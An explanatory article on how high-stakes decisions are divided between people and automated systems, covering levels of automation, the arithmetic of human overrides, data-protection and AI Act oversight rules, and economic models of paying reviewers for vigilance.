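# Dividing high-stakes decisions between people and automated systems

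## The question and the terms it uses

Hospitals, courts, welfare agencies, armed forces and companies use automated systems to help make decisions that can change a person's life, though people still take some part in most of these decisions. Engineers have argued about how to divide work between people and machines since the mid-twentieth century, at first over air traffic and industrial control rooms. Lawyers and computer scientists joined them once software began to score benefit claims, read X-rays and rank job applicants. They disagree about how much the person should do and whether that amount is the right thing to measure.

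### One claim and the jobs around it

A claim for disability benefit shows the range of choices. A claimant sends in forms and medical letters. An automated system uses them to estimate how likely the claimant is to meet the legal conditions, and recommends refusal. An official sees the score and the recommendation on a screen and signs, and the claimant gets a letter with a human name at the bottom.

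In the arrangement just described, the official approves decisions, and nothing goes out without a signature. The agency could have given that official a different job. The official could decide the claim from the papers and look at the score only afterwards, or never. An official who monitors would watch a dashboard while the system issues decisions, and stop it if refusals suddenly jumped. The agency could also let the system settle the clear claims and send the official only the doubtful ones, which computer scientists call deferral. Or the official could hear appeals from people the system has refused. An auditor would rework fifty finished cases a month from scratch to see how often the system goes wrong.

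Human involvement is the general term for what a person does in a decision and how much of it they do. A common shorthand sorts these roles by their place in a "loop". A person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop watches and can intervene, and a person out of the loop takes no part in single decisions. The shorthand is rough, since an official who hears appeals is out of the loop when the system refuses a claim but in it once the claimant complains. An article on Verfassungsblog (2025), a site about constitutional law, describes this arrangement in EU rules for online platforms, where software may make the first decision about a post and qualified staff come in only afterwards.

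The term "in the loop" also doesn't specify what the person does. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, describes human oversight as "the active involvement of at least one human operator". But an official who signs a decision may have read the whole file or only the system's score. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, guidance from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), addresses the second case. It repeats the position of European guidelines that a decision still counts as solely automated if someone routinely applies the system's output without any real influence on the result.

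A decision is AI-assisted when the output of an AI system (a score, a warning, a recommendation, a drafted text) informs it and a person has some part in deciding the outcome. Automation is an older and broader term that also covers systems without AI, such as autopilots and simple alarms. Much of the research on people who supervise machines began with these systems.

"High-stakes" has no agreed threshold. In ordinary use, it means that an error can deprive someone of their health, liberty, livelihood or life, and that the damage is hard to undo. Deciding a disability claim qualifies, because a claimant who is wrongly refused may go months without income before an appeal succeeds. In its checklist on human intervention, the EDPS (2026) calls for more formal and fail-safe oversight when processing personal data is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk, and accepts that lower-risk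 uses may justify lighter oversight.

### How engineers came to divide the work

In 1951, a group of psychologists under Paul Fitts wrote a report on the design of a future air traffic control system. They asked which functions should go to people and which to machines. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, identify this as the founding question of their field. Fitts's group answered it with a list of eleven statements, which de Winter and Dodou (2011) reprint in full in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. The list is summarized below.

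| People surpassed the machines of 1951 at | The machines of 1951 surpassed people at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly to control signals and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Doing repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly and then erasing it completely |
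| Storing very large amounts of information for a long time and recalling the relevant facts when needed | Reasoning deductively, including calculation |
| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Read literally, the list is a rule for assigning each function to whichever side does it better. The benefit agency would let the computer work out whether the claimant's income falls below the limit and leave the official to weigh two contradictory medical letters. Engineers later nicknamed the approach MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". However, de Winter and Dodou note that the people who wrote the list warned that nobody could foresee what future machines would do, and recognised that cost, training and the upkeep of skills might also matter. The warning was sound, since computers took over long-term storage decades ago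 and organisations now buy AI systems largely to find patterns and draw inferences from examples.

The list also has no room for mixtures, because each function goes wholly to one side. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, needed a vocabulary for mixtures. They studied remotely controlled vehicles for work under the sea, at a time when divers were reaching their limits of depth and nobody could build a robot to do unfamiliar jobs there on its own. Their scale has ten levels:

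1. The person does the whole job and gives the computer a finished decision to carry out.
2. The computer sets out the options.
3. The computer sets out the options and suggests one, which the person need not follow.
4. The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not carry it out.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. The computer selects an action and informs the person in time to stop it.
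7. The computer does the whole job and always informs the person afterwards.
8. The computer does the whole job and informs the person only on request.
9. The computer does the whole job and determines whether to inform the person.
10. The computer determines whether to do the job at all, and whether to inform the person if it does.

The official who signs is at level 5. Up to that level the person is in the loop. At level 6 the person is on the loop, and from level 7 upwards the system makes individual decisions without a person. The top four levels differ mainly in what the person is told, which matters when someone has to audit the system or hear an appeal. An auditor can still ask for every case at level 8, but at level 10 may not learn that a case existed.

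A scale about selecting and carrying out actions covers only part of what software does, however. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore divided a task into four stages, each of which a designer can automate to a different level. A hospital patient with a worsening infection could meet all of them:

- **Information acquisition:** a bedside monitor tracks pulse and temperature and alerts a nurse to an abnormal reading.
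- **Information analysis:** software combines the readings with laboratory results and gives a likely diagnosis.
- **Decision selection:** the software recommends an antibiotic and a dose.
- **Action implementation:** an infusion pump delivers the drug.

The hospital can automate either stage without automating the other. Software may make the diagnosis while a doctor freely chooses the treatment, or a doctor's diagnosis may automatically determine the treatment.

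The degree of automation is how much of a task the system does, from gathering information through analysis and choice to action. It increases with a higher level within a stage or with a later stage, but these two criteria can't rank every pair of systems. Suppose one system makes the diagnosis entirely by itself and stops there, while another gives only weak help with the diagnosis but also suggests a drug. Neither is clearly more automated, so the hospital couldn't choose between them using a rule that only called for "less automation".

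### The objection that the job itself changes

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, argue that automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. They reject the view, which both the list and the scales encourage, that a task is a fixed set of pieces, some of which move from the person to the machine while the rest stay the same. In their view, a tally of who does what doesn't capture automation's real effects, and designers should ask instead how to make people and automation "get along together".

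In the benefit office, for example, the official used to read the letters to decide a claim, and learned the case by doing so. Now the official reads the system's score. Checking a score is a different task from judging a claim. It requires some idea of how the system tends to fail, and the official may have to do it without the knowledge that came from reading the letters. The official also has new work, such as explaining to an angry claimant a score that the official did not produce.

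Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that process plant designers who try to eliminate the operator still leave behind the tasks they cannot automate. The operator can end up with "an arbitrary collection of tasks" and little support for them. Bainbridge also observed that the company installs the automatic system because it does the work better than the operator, yet asks the operator to make sure that it is working.

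De Winter and Dodou still defend the list. They treat it as a theory of which functions people in fact automate, and argue that it captures the main regularity, which is that people automate functions that machines perform better. They add that the 1951 report had already identified problems that Bainbridge later made famous. Their defence does not fully conflict with the objection, because the list may describe the history of automation well and still leave open whether the person can do the job that remains. Parasuraman and his co-authors, whose stages are often used to divide up tasks, also accepted the objection's premise, writing in their abstract that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". According to Dekker and Woods, a designer cannot predict how the official and the system will perform together by measuring each alone.

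### Measuring what the person adds

Invented numbers help explain the remaining terms. Suppose the agency handles 1,000 claims, each of which it should either grant or refuse. The system's recommendation is wrong in 100 of them. The official sees every recommendation and decides against 58, and each of these decisions is an override. Forty of the overrides correct a wrong recommendation, and the other 18 replace a right recommendation with a wrong decision.

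The catch rate is the share of the system's errors that the person corrects, here 40 out of 100, or 40%. The false-override rate is the share of the system's correct outputs that the person wrongly changes, here 18 out of 900, or 2%. The agency ends up with 60 errors that the official missed and 18 that the official introduced, 78 in all.

Whether 78 errors is a good result depends on the comparison. If the official would have made 150 errors without the system, the pair does better than the person alone, which researchers call augmentation. The pair also does better than the system alone, which makes 100 errors, so it achieves synergy, which means outperforming the better of the two. If the false-override rate were 5% instead, the official would override 45 correct recommendations and the pair would make 105 errors. That would still be augmentation but not synergy, because the system alone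 would make fewer errors.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) set out this distinction for studies of people working with AI and noted that many of them test only for augmentation. The same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, use both baselines in *AutoAnalysis* (2026). They compare each pairing of person and AI with the person alone and, where an experiment also tested the AI alone, with the better of the two. The second baseline matters because augmentation is sometimes easy to achieve. An official who signs every recommendation unread would finish with 100 errors instead of 150, which counts as augmentation even though the official contributed nothing.

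Over-reliance means accepting the system's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses these definitions. It also makes the earlier point about the unread signature, that someone who always follows an accurate system may perform well but is merely complying. In the first version of the example, the 60 missed errors are cases of over-reliance, and the 18 correct recommendations that were rejected are cases of under-reliance.

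Some researchers count over-reliance more strictly. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) records the person's own judgement before showing the advice, and counts only cases where the person abandoned a correct judgement for wrong advice. If the official would have got 25 of the 60 missed cases wrong without the advice, the strict count is 35. This count isolates the harm done by the advice, but it requires a recorded first judgement, and an official who sees the score on opening the file never makes one. Over-reliance figures from experiments and working offices may therefore measure different things.

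Over-reliance in either sense is a behavior. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) separates it from trust, which is an attitude. For example, an official may distrust the system and sign anyway because the queue is long. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output, or the absence of one, instead of doing one's own checking. Many systems only raise flags, and an official who has come to expect a flag on every bad claim may stop checking the rest. Return-to-manual performance measures how well a person does the task after the automation has failed, for instance when the scoring system goes down and the official has to judge claims from the letters again.

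### Two yardsticks

One way to judge the benefit office is by how much people are involved in its decisions: whether a person takes part in each one, at what point, and with what power to change it. Legal duties to involve a person are mostly written in these terms. Even without knowing which claims deserved to succeed, an inspector can check that an official has the authority and time to disagree. A person who takes part may also notice a kind of failure that nobody thought to measure. Some people hold that a claimant is owed a human being who answers for a refusal, however accurate the system is. Bainbridge expected people to keep a substantial role in automated systems partly for reasons other than efficiency, one being that the public would not accept high-risk systems with no human component.

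The rival standard is joint performance, meaning how good the final decisions are when person and system work together, measured by outcomes such as errors, harm and fairness. The argument for it is that a wrongly refused claimant is just as poor whether or not an official signed the letter, and that a signature that corrects nothing takes up time and may reassure people who ought to be worried. The EDPS checklist partly supports this view when it warns that the effectiveness of oversight depends significantly on its design and implementation. But applying this standard requires more information. Someone has to establish which decisions were right and decide how many wrongly paid claims are as bad as one wrongly refused.

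The best way to divide the work can depend on whether the goal is human involvement or the joint performance of people and the system. With the same staff, the agency could have officials sign all 1,000 claims at a few minutes each, or give them the hundred most doubtful claims and time to read the letters. It should keep the signatures if the goal is involvement, but to choose based on joint performance, it would need to compare the errors under each arrangement, which it may never have done.

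## What laws and official policies ask of the human

Legal texts show which yardstick governments have chosen. They can't show how officials behave or whether decisions have improved, but they do show what an inspector could hold the benefit agency to. A rule can test four things about the official who signs:

- **Presence:** did a person take part in the decision?
- **Authority:** could that person have changed it?
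- **Competence:** did that person know enough to judge the system's output?
- **Results:** were the final decisions any good?

The first three describe human involvement. Only the last is a test of joint performance.

### Green's survey of 41 policies

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, collected 41 documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of algorithms in government. Green searched for recent laws on AI and privacy, followed leads in academic articles and news stories, and gathered manuals, policies and court rulings on two controversial kinds of American risk-scoring tool, one used in criminal courts and the other in child welfare. Twenty-three of the documents were passed or proposed laws, eight were official guidance, and ten concerned the two kinds of tool. Green then read each document for its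 central principle and found three approaches, listed here from least to most demanding:

- **Restricting "solely" automated decisions (20 documents).** All of these are laws or bills. Twelve also give people a right to have a human look at the decision afterwards.
- **Emphasising human discretion (14 documents).** Canada's directive on automated decision-making, for example, requires a human to make the final decision when a federal agency's choice is likely to have a high impact.
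- **Requiring "meaningful" human input (7 documents).** None of them defines the word precisely. Between them they suggest that reviewers must be able to disagree with the system, understand how it works, and weigh other relevant information.

The counts describe Green's collection and don't reliably show how common each approach is worldwide. All ten documents about the risk-scoring tools were in the discretion group, which would have had only four documents without them.

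Green's first criticism is that people can't reliably do what the rules expect of them. A ban on solely automated decisions misses most of the disputed systems in government, because a person already signs off on their decisions. Letting people override a system often fails too. In several American jurisdictions, judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. However, Green also reports an evaluation in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their tool's errors.

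The other criticism is that oversight rules make flawed systems look acceptable and shift the blame to front-line staff. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely a defendant is to be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score can't improve sentences unless it changes some of them. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators, though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

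The first criticism depends on experiments and court records from before 2022, so newer evidence could weaken it. The second would hold even if reviewers did their job well, because agency leaders could still blame the reviewer when something went wrong. Green proposes that agencies instead justify each algorithm with evidence and win public approval before using it.

### Rules that turn on the word "solely"

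The model for Green's largest group is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from judging human behaviour by automated processing alone. Article 22 applies to decisions about a person that rest "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing a disability claim clearly has such effects. An organisation may automate such a decision only if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent routes, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the outcome. The conditions are stricter for health data, so the agency with the medical letters would also need explicit consent or grounds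 of substantial public interest.

Read literally, "solely" would limit Article 22 to decisions with no human involvement, so the agency could avoid the article by having someone sign each decision. European regulators closed that gap in 2017 with guidelines under which a token review doesn't count. The Court of Justice of the EU went further in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. It held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision when the lender who receives it "draws strongly" on it. As Rijo explains, this brought credit bureaus as well as lenders under Article 22. After the ruling, the score's influence on the outcome matters, and a person's name on the letter doesn't show how strong that influence was.

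The penalties can be large. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber about €825 million. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French authority that cooperated in the case, Uber's systems had suspended drivers for suspected fraud and suspended or permanently removed them for low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions, which cost drivers their income from the platform. According to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber will appeal and maintains that its policies include human reviews.

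The European Commission has also tried to soften Article 22. *The Digital Omnibus*, a commentary by the digital rights network EDRi, notes that an early compromise text among member states left out the change.

The British Parliament kept the word "solely" but changed its consequences. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. They took effect on 5 February 2026, and Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the result as a shift from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards. The four articles work as follows:

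- **22A** defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relies on profiling.
- **22B** keeps a restriction for sensitive data such as health records. The organisation needs explicit consent, or else a contract or legal basis together with a substantial public interest.
- **22C** requires four safeguards for automated decisions: information, a chance to make representations, human intervention on request, and a way to contest the outcome.
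- **22D** lets a minister specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

The same Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity "to accept, reject or influence the decision". An official's chance to object would be enough under that test even if the official never looked at the decision, but not under Article 22A.

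The UK data protection regulator, the ICO, has proposed a demanding reading of "meaningful" human involvement. Its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), sets out five criteria. The person should review the decision in time to affect the outcome, be able to influence it, have the discretion and authority to alter it, understand the system's logic and limits, and take the relevant data into account. These criteria apply to every decision, and organisations should record how the person took part. Designing the system or entering the data doesn't count as involvement.

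Spot checks don't count as meaningful involvement under the draft either, so the benefit office auditor who reworks fifty finished cases a month doesn't provide it. The official who hears appeals doesn't provide it because the refusal has already taken effect by then. If the agency uses deferral, the claims that the system settles alone are solely automated, even if deferral produces fewer errors than having someone sign all 1,000.

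The ICO's guidance on AI and automated decisions was probably still a draft in late 2026. The consultation closed on 29 May, and on 13 November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, still listed the guidance as forthcoming. A statutory code of practice should follow. Regulations in force since 12 May require the regulator to produce one, according to *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Arnold & Porter.

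California's privacy regulations on automated decision-making technology recognise human involvement only if a person meets three conditions. The person must know how to interpret and use the output, must review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. If a business relies on the output without such a person, the technology counts as replacing human decision-making. The duties apply from 1 January 2027 and bind only businesses, so a lender or private employer would have to meet them but a state benefit agency would not.

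### The incentive to add a nominal reviewer

These rules give organizations an incentive to add a human reviewer, because doing so can take a system outside the rules. An organization that openly automates a refusal must inform the claimant and hear objections, but those duties no longer apply once a person takes a meaningful part in the decision.

Suppose an official needs twenty minutes to read a claim properly and one minute to sign it unread. For 1,000 claims, reading takes about 333 hours and signing about 17. If an inspector can't tell the two apart, the agency can appear to fall outside the rule on automated decisions without spending the time to read the claims. A claimant whose claim is signed unread gets a decision that software effectively made, and in practice may lose the safeguards that an openly automated refusal would have carried.

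Some evidence suggests that organisations behave this way. Reed Smith's *ICO's AI code of practice on the horizon*, another law firm's briefing, summarises the UK regulator's findings on recruitment. Many organisations claimed to include human review, which would take them outside the restrictions, but the review was often inconsistent or superficial. Applicants didn't know that the process included automated decisions. The findings don't establish motive, since a recruiter may have planned a proper review and then run out of staff. The regulator's draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also cites evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

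An organisation's incentive to appoint a nominal reviewer depends on which legal requirements the reviewer lets it avoid. In the UK, the incentive is now fairly weak for ordinary personal data, because a company can openly automate decisions if it provides the four safeguards. It is stronger for health data, where automation without a reviewer may be unlawful. A benefit agency that uses health data therefore has more to gain from a nominal reviewer than an online shop does.

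A stricter definition of "meaningful" helps only if someone can check whether it is met. Green notes that guidance from European and British regulators treats very frequent agreement with the system as a sign that a decision is really automated. But the number of overrides is a poor measure of their quality. The official in the earlier example made 58 overrides and left the agency with 78 errors. An official who overrode 58 recommendations at random would have the same override rate but would, on average, correct about 6 errors and introduce about 52, leaving about 146. An official who worries about looking like a rubber stamp could also raise the rate by disagreeing at random.

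### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act bases its duties on what a system is for, so software that assesses eligibility for public benefits is high-risk whether or not an official signs off on the decision. An exception covers systems that don't materially influence decisions, such as those doing a narrow preparatory task, unless they profile people.

Article 14 governs human oversight. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* has five paragraphs. Paragraph 1 requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, to design them so that people can oversee them "effectively" during use. Paragraph 2 gives the purpose, which is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Under paragraph 3 the oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context, and the provider either builds the measures in or specifies them for the deployer, the organisation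 that uses the system. Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- (a) understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- (b) remain aware of their possible automation bias
- (c) interpret the output correctly
- (d) decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- (e) intervene, or bring it to a safe halt with a "stop" button or similar procedure

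Clause (b) names a psychological bias, automation bias, which is unusual for a law. But it only requires that overseers can remain aware of the bias, and an official who knows about it may still miss 60 of 100 errors. The clause does not set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, or require anyone to measure the share they do catch.

Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified it. If each catches 40% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, together they catch 64%, because a false match gets past both 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). But their mistakes may well coincide, because both look at the same pair of faces. Green cites a study of live facial recognition in London in which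 police judged matches correct at three times the true rate. If both officers are that overconfident, the second will catch few of the false matches the first missed. EU or national law can also waive the two-person rule as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can deprive someone of their liberty.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Support matters because an official with full formal authority may still have too many claims to review each one carefully. The Act doesn't specify how much time or help is enough.

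It is also hard to test whether oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) cites Article 14 as a key example of a requirement that traditional compliance testing can't easily address. An inspector can test a stop button by pressing it, but can't check an official's understanding as simply.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The benefit agency could therefore run an existing system for more than three years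 before Article 14 applies to it. The same regulation softened a separate duty to train staff to use AI. Organisations must now support their staff's AI literacy but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

### Weapons and the promises of autumn 2026

The 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't fix what level is appropriate. US military policy doesn't require a person to approve each use of force. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, so a commander may exercise the required judgment by choosing where and when to activate it.

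The directive is more concrete about evidence. Many autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. The military must test systems under realistic conditions, train operators, and design controls that trained operators can readily understand. These requirements address whether weapon and operator work together in practice, which Article 22 of the GDPR does not. However, they apply before fielding, and operators may behave differently under fire than in a trial.

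In a speech on 30 November 2026, published by the UK Prime Minister's Office as *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He proposed a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Britain would pursue it through its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The compact is a proposal for negotiation and is not binding.

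Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September. According to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, a report in THE Journal, the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. These rules govern the system's behaviour, whereas most laws place obligations on the organisation and its reviewers. They would protect an official's power to stop the system but wouldn't help that official notice a wrongly refused claim. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

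### What each rule tests

The table applies the four tests to the legal rules and the weapons directive. For the GDPR and the UK articles, it also covers the regulators' guidance, which supplies most of the detail.

| Rule | Presence | Authority | Competence | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Yes, in each significant decision | Yes, through guidelines | Yes, through guidelines | No |
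| UK Articles 22A to 22D | Yes, in each significant decision | Yes, in draft guidance | Yes, in draft guidance | No |
| UK intelligence services | Only an opportunity to take part | Yes | No | No |
| California's privacy rules | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Oversight during use, with two people for remote biometric identification | Yes | Yes | Reducing risk is the aim, with no measure of joint performance |
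| US Directive 3000.09 | "Appropriate" human judgement, with no approval of each strike | Yes | Yes, through training | Realistic tests before fielding |

Governments have mostly moved from checking only that a person is involved to also checking that the person has authority and competence. They have done much less to check whether that person improves the results. A trained, attentive official who is free to disagree with the system could satisfy every data protection rule in the table, and the agency could still end up with 105 errors when the system alone would have made 100. The AI Act separately requires high-risk systems to be accurate, but testing a system's accuracy doesn't cover what the official does with its output. Some sector regulators do test the person and the system together.

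## Formal models of when a person improves on the system

Simple arithmetic shows when an official's review starts to do more harm than good. Let *e* be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, *c* the official's catch rate and *f* the official's false-override rate. Review removes a share *c* × *e* of all decisions from the pile of errors and adds a share *f* × (1 − *e*) to it, so it reduces errors only if

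*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*)

When the system's error rate *e* is small, the official has few chances to correct a mistake and many chances to introduce one.

Suppose the benefit agency handles 10,000 claims, and its official catches 40% of the system's errors and wrongly changes 3% of the system's correct outputs. The table compares a system that is wrong in 5% of claims with one that is wrong in 1%.

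| | System wrong in 5% | System wrong in 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the system | 500 | 100 |
| Errors the official catches | 200 | 40 |
| Errors the official adds | 285 | 297 |
| Errors after review | 585 | 357 |
| Accuracy without review | 95% | 99% |
| Accuracy with review | 94.15% | 96.43% |
| False-override rate at which review breaks even | 2.1% | 0.4% |

Even at a false-override rate of just 3%, an official with these rates improves a system only if it is wrong in more than about 7% of cases.

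*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) uses the same accounting for a method that overrides a majority vote. The change in accuracy is the number of wrong answers corrected minus the number of right answers made wrong, divided by the total number of cases. Claims that nobody overrode don't affect the change, so an auditor who only wants to know whether review reduces errors can recheck the 485 overridden claims and skip the other 9,515. If each claim is either granted or refused, review helps when more than half of the overrides are right, and here only 41% are. With more than two options, an override can also replace one wrong answer with another, such as a different wrong dose, which leaves accuracy unchanged.

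### Costs and caution

The condition so far treats every error as equally bad. Suppose an uncaught system error is ten times as bad as an error the official adds. This could be true where officials review only refusals, because the system's errors there leave disabled people without income, while the official's errors result in payments to people who don't qualify. With the first system, the 200 caught errors then count as 2,000, against 285 added. With the second, the 40 caught errors count as 400, against 297. Review is worthwhile with both systems under this weighting, although it still lowers unweighted accuracy.

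The second result depends heavily on how bad a wrong refusal is relative to a wrong payment. Reviewing the better system's decisions is worthwhile only if a wrong refusal is at least 7.4 times as bad, while for the weaker system 1.4 times is enough. An agency that considered a wrong refusal five times as bad would keep the reviewers for the weaker system and drop them for the better one.

The official's two rates also depend on each other, since a more suspicious official catches more errors but also spoils more correct outputs. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, has separate measures for how well someone can tell the two apart and how readily they act. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies it to people who check AI output, and warns that a test rewards suspicion if it scores only the errors they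 catch. According to *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), the best threshold for acting depends on how common the signal is, how well the person detects it, and how serious each kind of mistake is.

The standard version of the theory assumes bell-shaped distributions. Suppose all errors are equally serious and the official in the table gets no better at telling good outputs from bad ones, but overrides only when much surer. At the best threshold for the 5% system, the catch rate falls to 16% and the false-override rate to 0.44%. The official catches 80 errors and adds 41, so accuracy rises to 95.4%. At the best threshold for the 1% system, the official catches about two errors and adds about one, so the official should almost always leave the output alone.

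A reviewer who lowers accuracy may therefore have sound judgement but override too often. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) similarly concludes that leaning towards accepting AI advice helps people when the AI is more accurate than they are and can hurt when it is less accurate. But to choose the right threshold, the official has to know roughly how often the system is wrong, and they can't know that if they never learn what happened to past claims.

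### Evidence that both sides share

An official can catch the system's error only by having information the system lacks or by interpreting the same evidence better. If both rely on the same misleading medical letter, they will probably make the same mistake. An official who has watched the claimant struggle to stand up has private information and is more likely to notice the error.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the value of independent evidence with a rare disease that affects 0.1% of patients. A doctor and an AI system each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. After one flag, the chance that the patient has the disease is 6.5%. If both raise a flag and their evidence is independent, the chance rises to 83.1%. But if both flags rest on the same feature of the same X-ray, the second adds no information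 and the chance stays at 6.5%. A doctor who treats these two flags as independent would be 83% sure of a diagnosis that is probably wrong. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect.

Their model generalizes this to show when advice helps. A person estimates an unknown quantity, such as the hours of care a claimant needs each week, and the loss is the square of the error. There are many independent, equally informative clues. The person and the AI each see some of them, and the overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The benefit of AI advice equals the value of its new information minus a penalty for using it badly.

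AI advice could never worsen the decisions of someone who combined the two sources perfectly. A person with correlation neglect counts the shared clues twice. Amin and colleagues derive formulas for when it is best for this person to decide alone, for the person to decide with AI advice, and for the AI to decide alone. The table applies the formulas to a case in which the person's clues carry as much information as the background knowledge available before anyone looks at the claim. The last three columns give the AI's information as a multiple of the person's.

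| Overlap | Person alone is best | Person with AI advice is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Never | Up to 5.7 | Above 5.7 |
| 45% | Never | Up to 1.55 | Above 1.55 |
| 67% | Below 0.68 | 0.68 to 1.10 | Above 1.10 |
| 85% | Below 1 | Never | Above 1 |

When the overlap is below one half, even a weak AI helps. Above one half, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, because the harm from double counting outweighs the benefit of the few new clues. Above a second boundary, 75% in this case, the agency should use either the person or the AI and never have one advise the other. An official who reads only the letters the system has already processed is probably near the bottom of the table, and one who interviews claimants is nearer the top.

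Amin and colleagues conclude that the AI eventually performs best on its own if it keeps improving and people keep misusing it in the same way. Their assumptions limit this conclusion. The AI can use only the clues it has access to, so at 10% overlap it may never reach the threshold of 5.7 times as much information as an official who meets the claimant. People may also learn to discount shared evidence, which would raise the threshold. Amin and colleagues leave measuring overlap in practice to future work, so nobody can yet place a real benefit office or hospital in the table with confidence.

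### The price of vigilance

The models above take the official's catch rate as given, but careful checking is tiring and a manager usually can't see whether it happened. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, treat the catch rate as something an employer has to pay for. Reviewers decide how much effort to make. More effort catches more of the AI's errors but is more burdensome for the reviewer, and a reviewer who makes no effort can submit the AI's output unchanged.

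If the agency pays the official a fixed sum for each correct decision, effort changes the official's pay only when the system is wrong, so the reward for effort shrinks as the system improves. In the simplest model, the catch rate equals effort, measured from 0 to 1, and the cost of effort is half its square. The official then chooses effort equal to the payment multiplied by the system's error rate. To get a 40% catch rate, the agency must pay 8 units per correct decision if the system is wrong in 5% of cases, and 40 units if it is wrong in 1%. Nearly all of that money goes to the official for decisions the system got right by itself.

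Yin and colleagues prove that under any payment proportional to accuracy, the required pay grows at least in proportion to one divided by the error rate. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School had already found a special case, which they named the human-AI contracting paradox. For more elaborate schemes, such as bonuses for reaching an accuracy target, Yin and colleagues prove only that pay must keep rising as the error rate falls, though perhaps slowly. For a reviewer who is indifferent to risk, cutting the error rate from 5% to 1% raises the proven minimum pay by about half under these schemes, compared with a fivefold increase under simple payment per correct decision.

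A company may respond by dropping the reviewers and accepting occasional failures. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of Bastani and Cachon's research, adds that the company may delay better AI or choose a less reliable system to keep people alert. A legal duty to keep a reviewer prevents the company from dropping the role but doesn't make it pay for the reviewer's attention.

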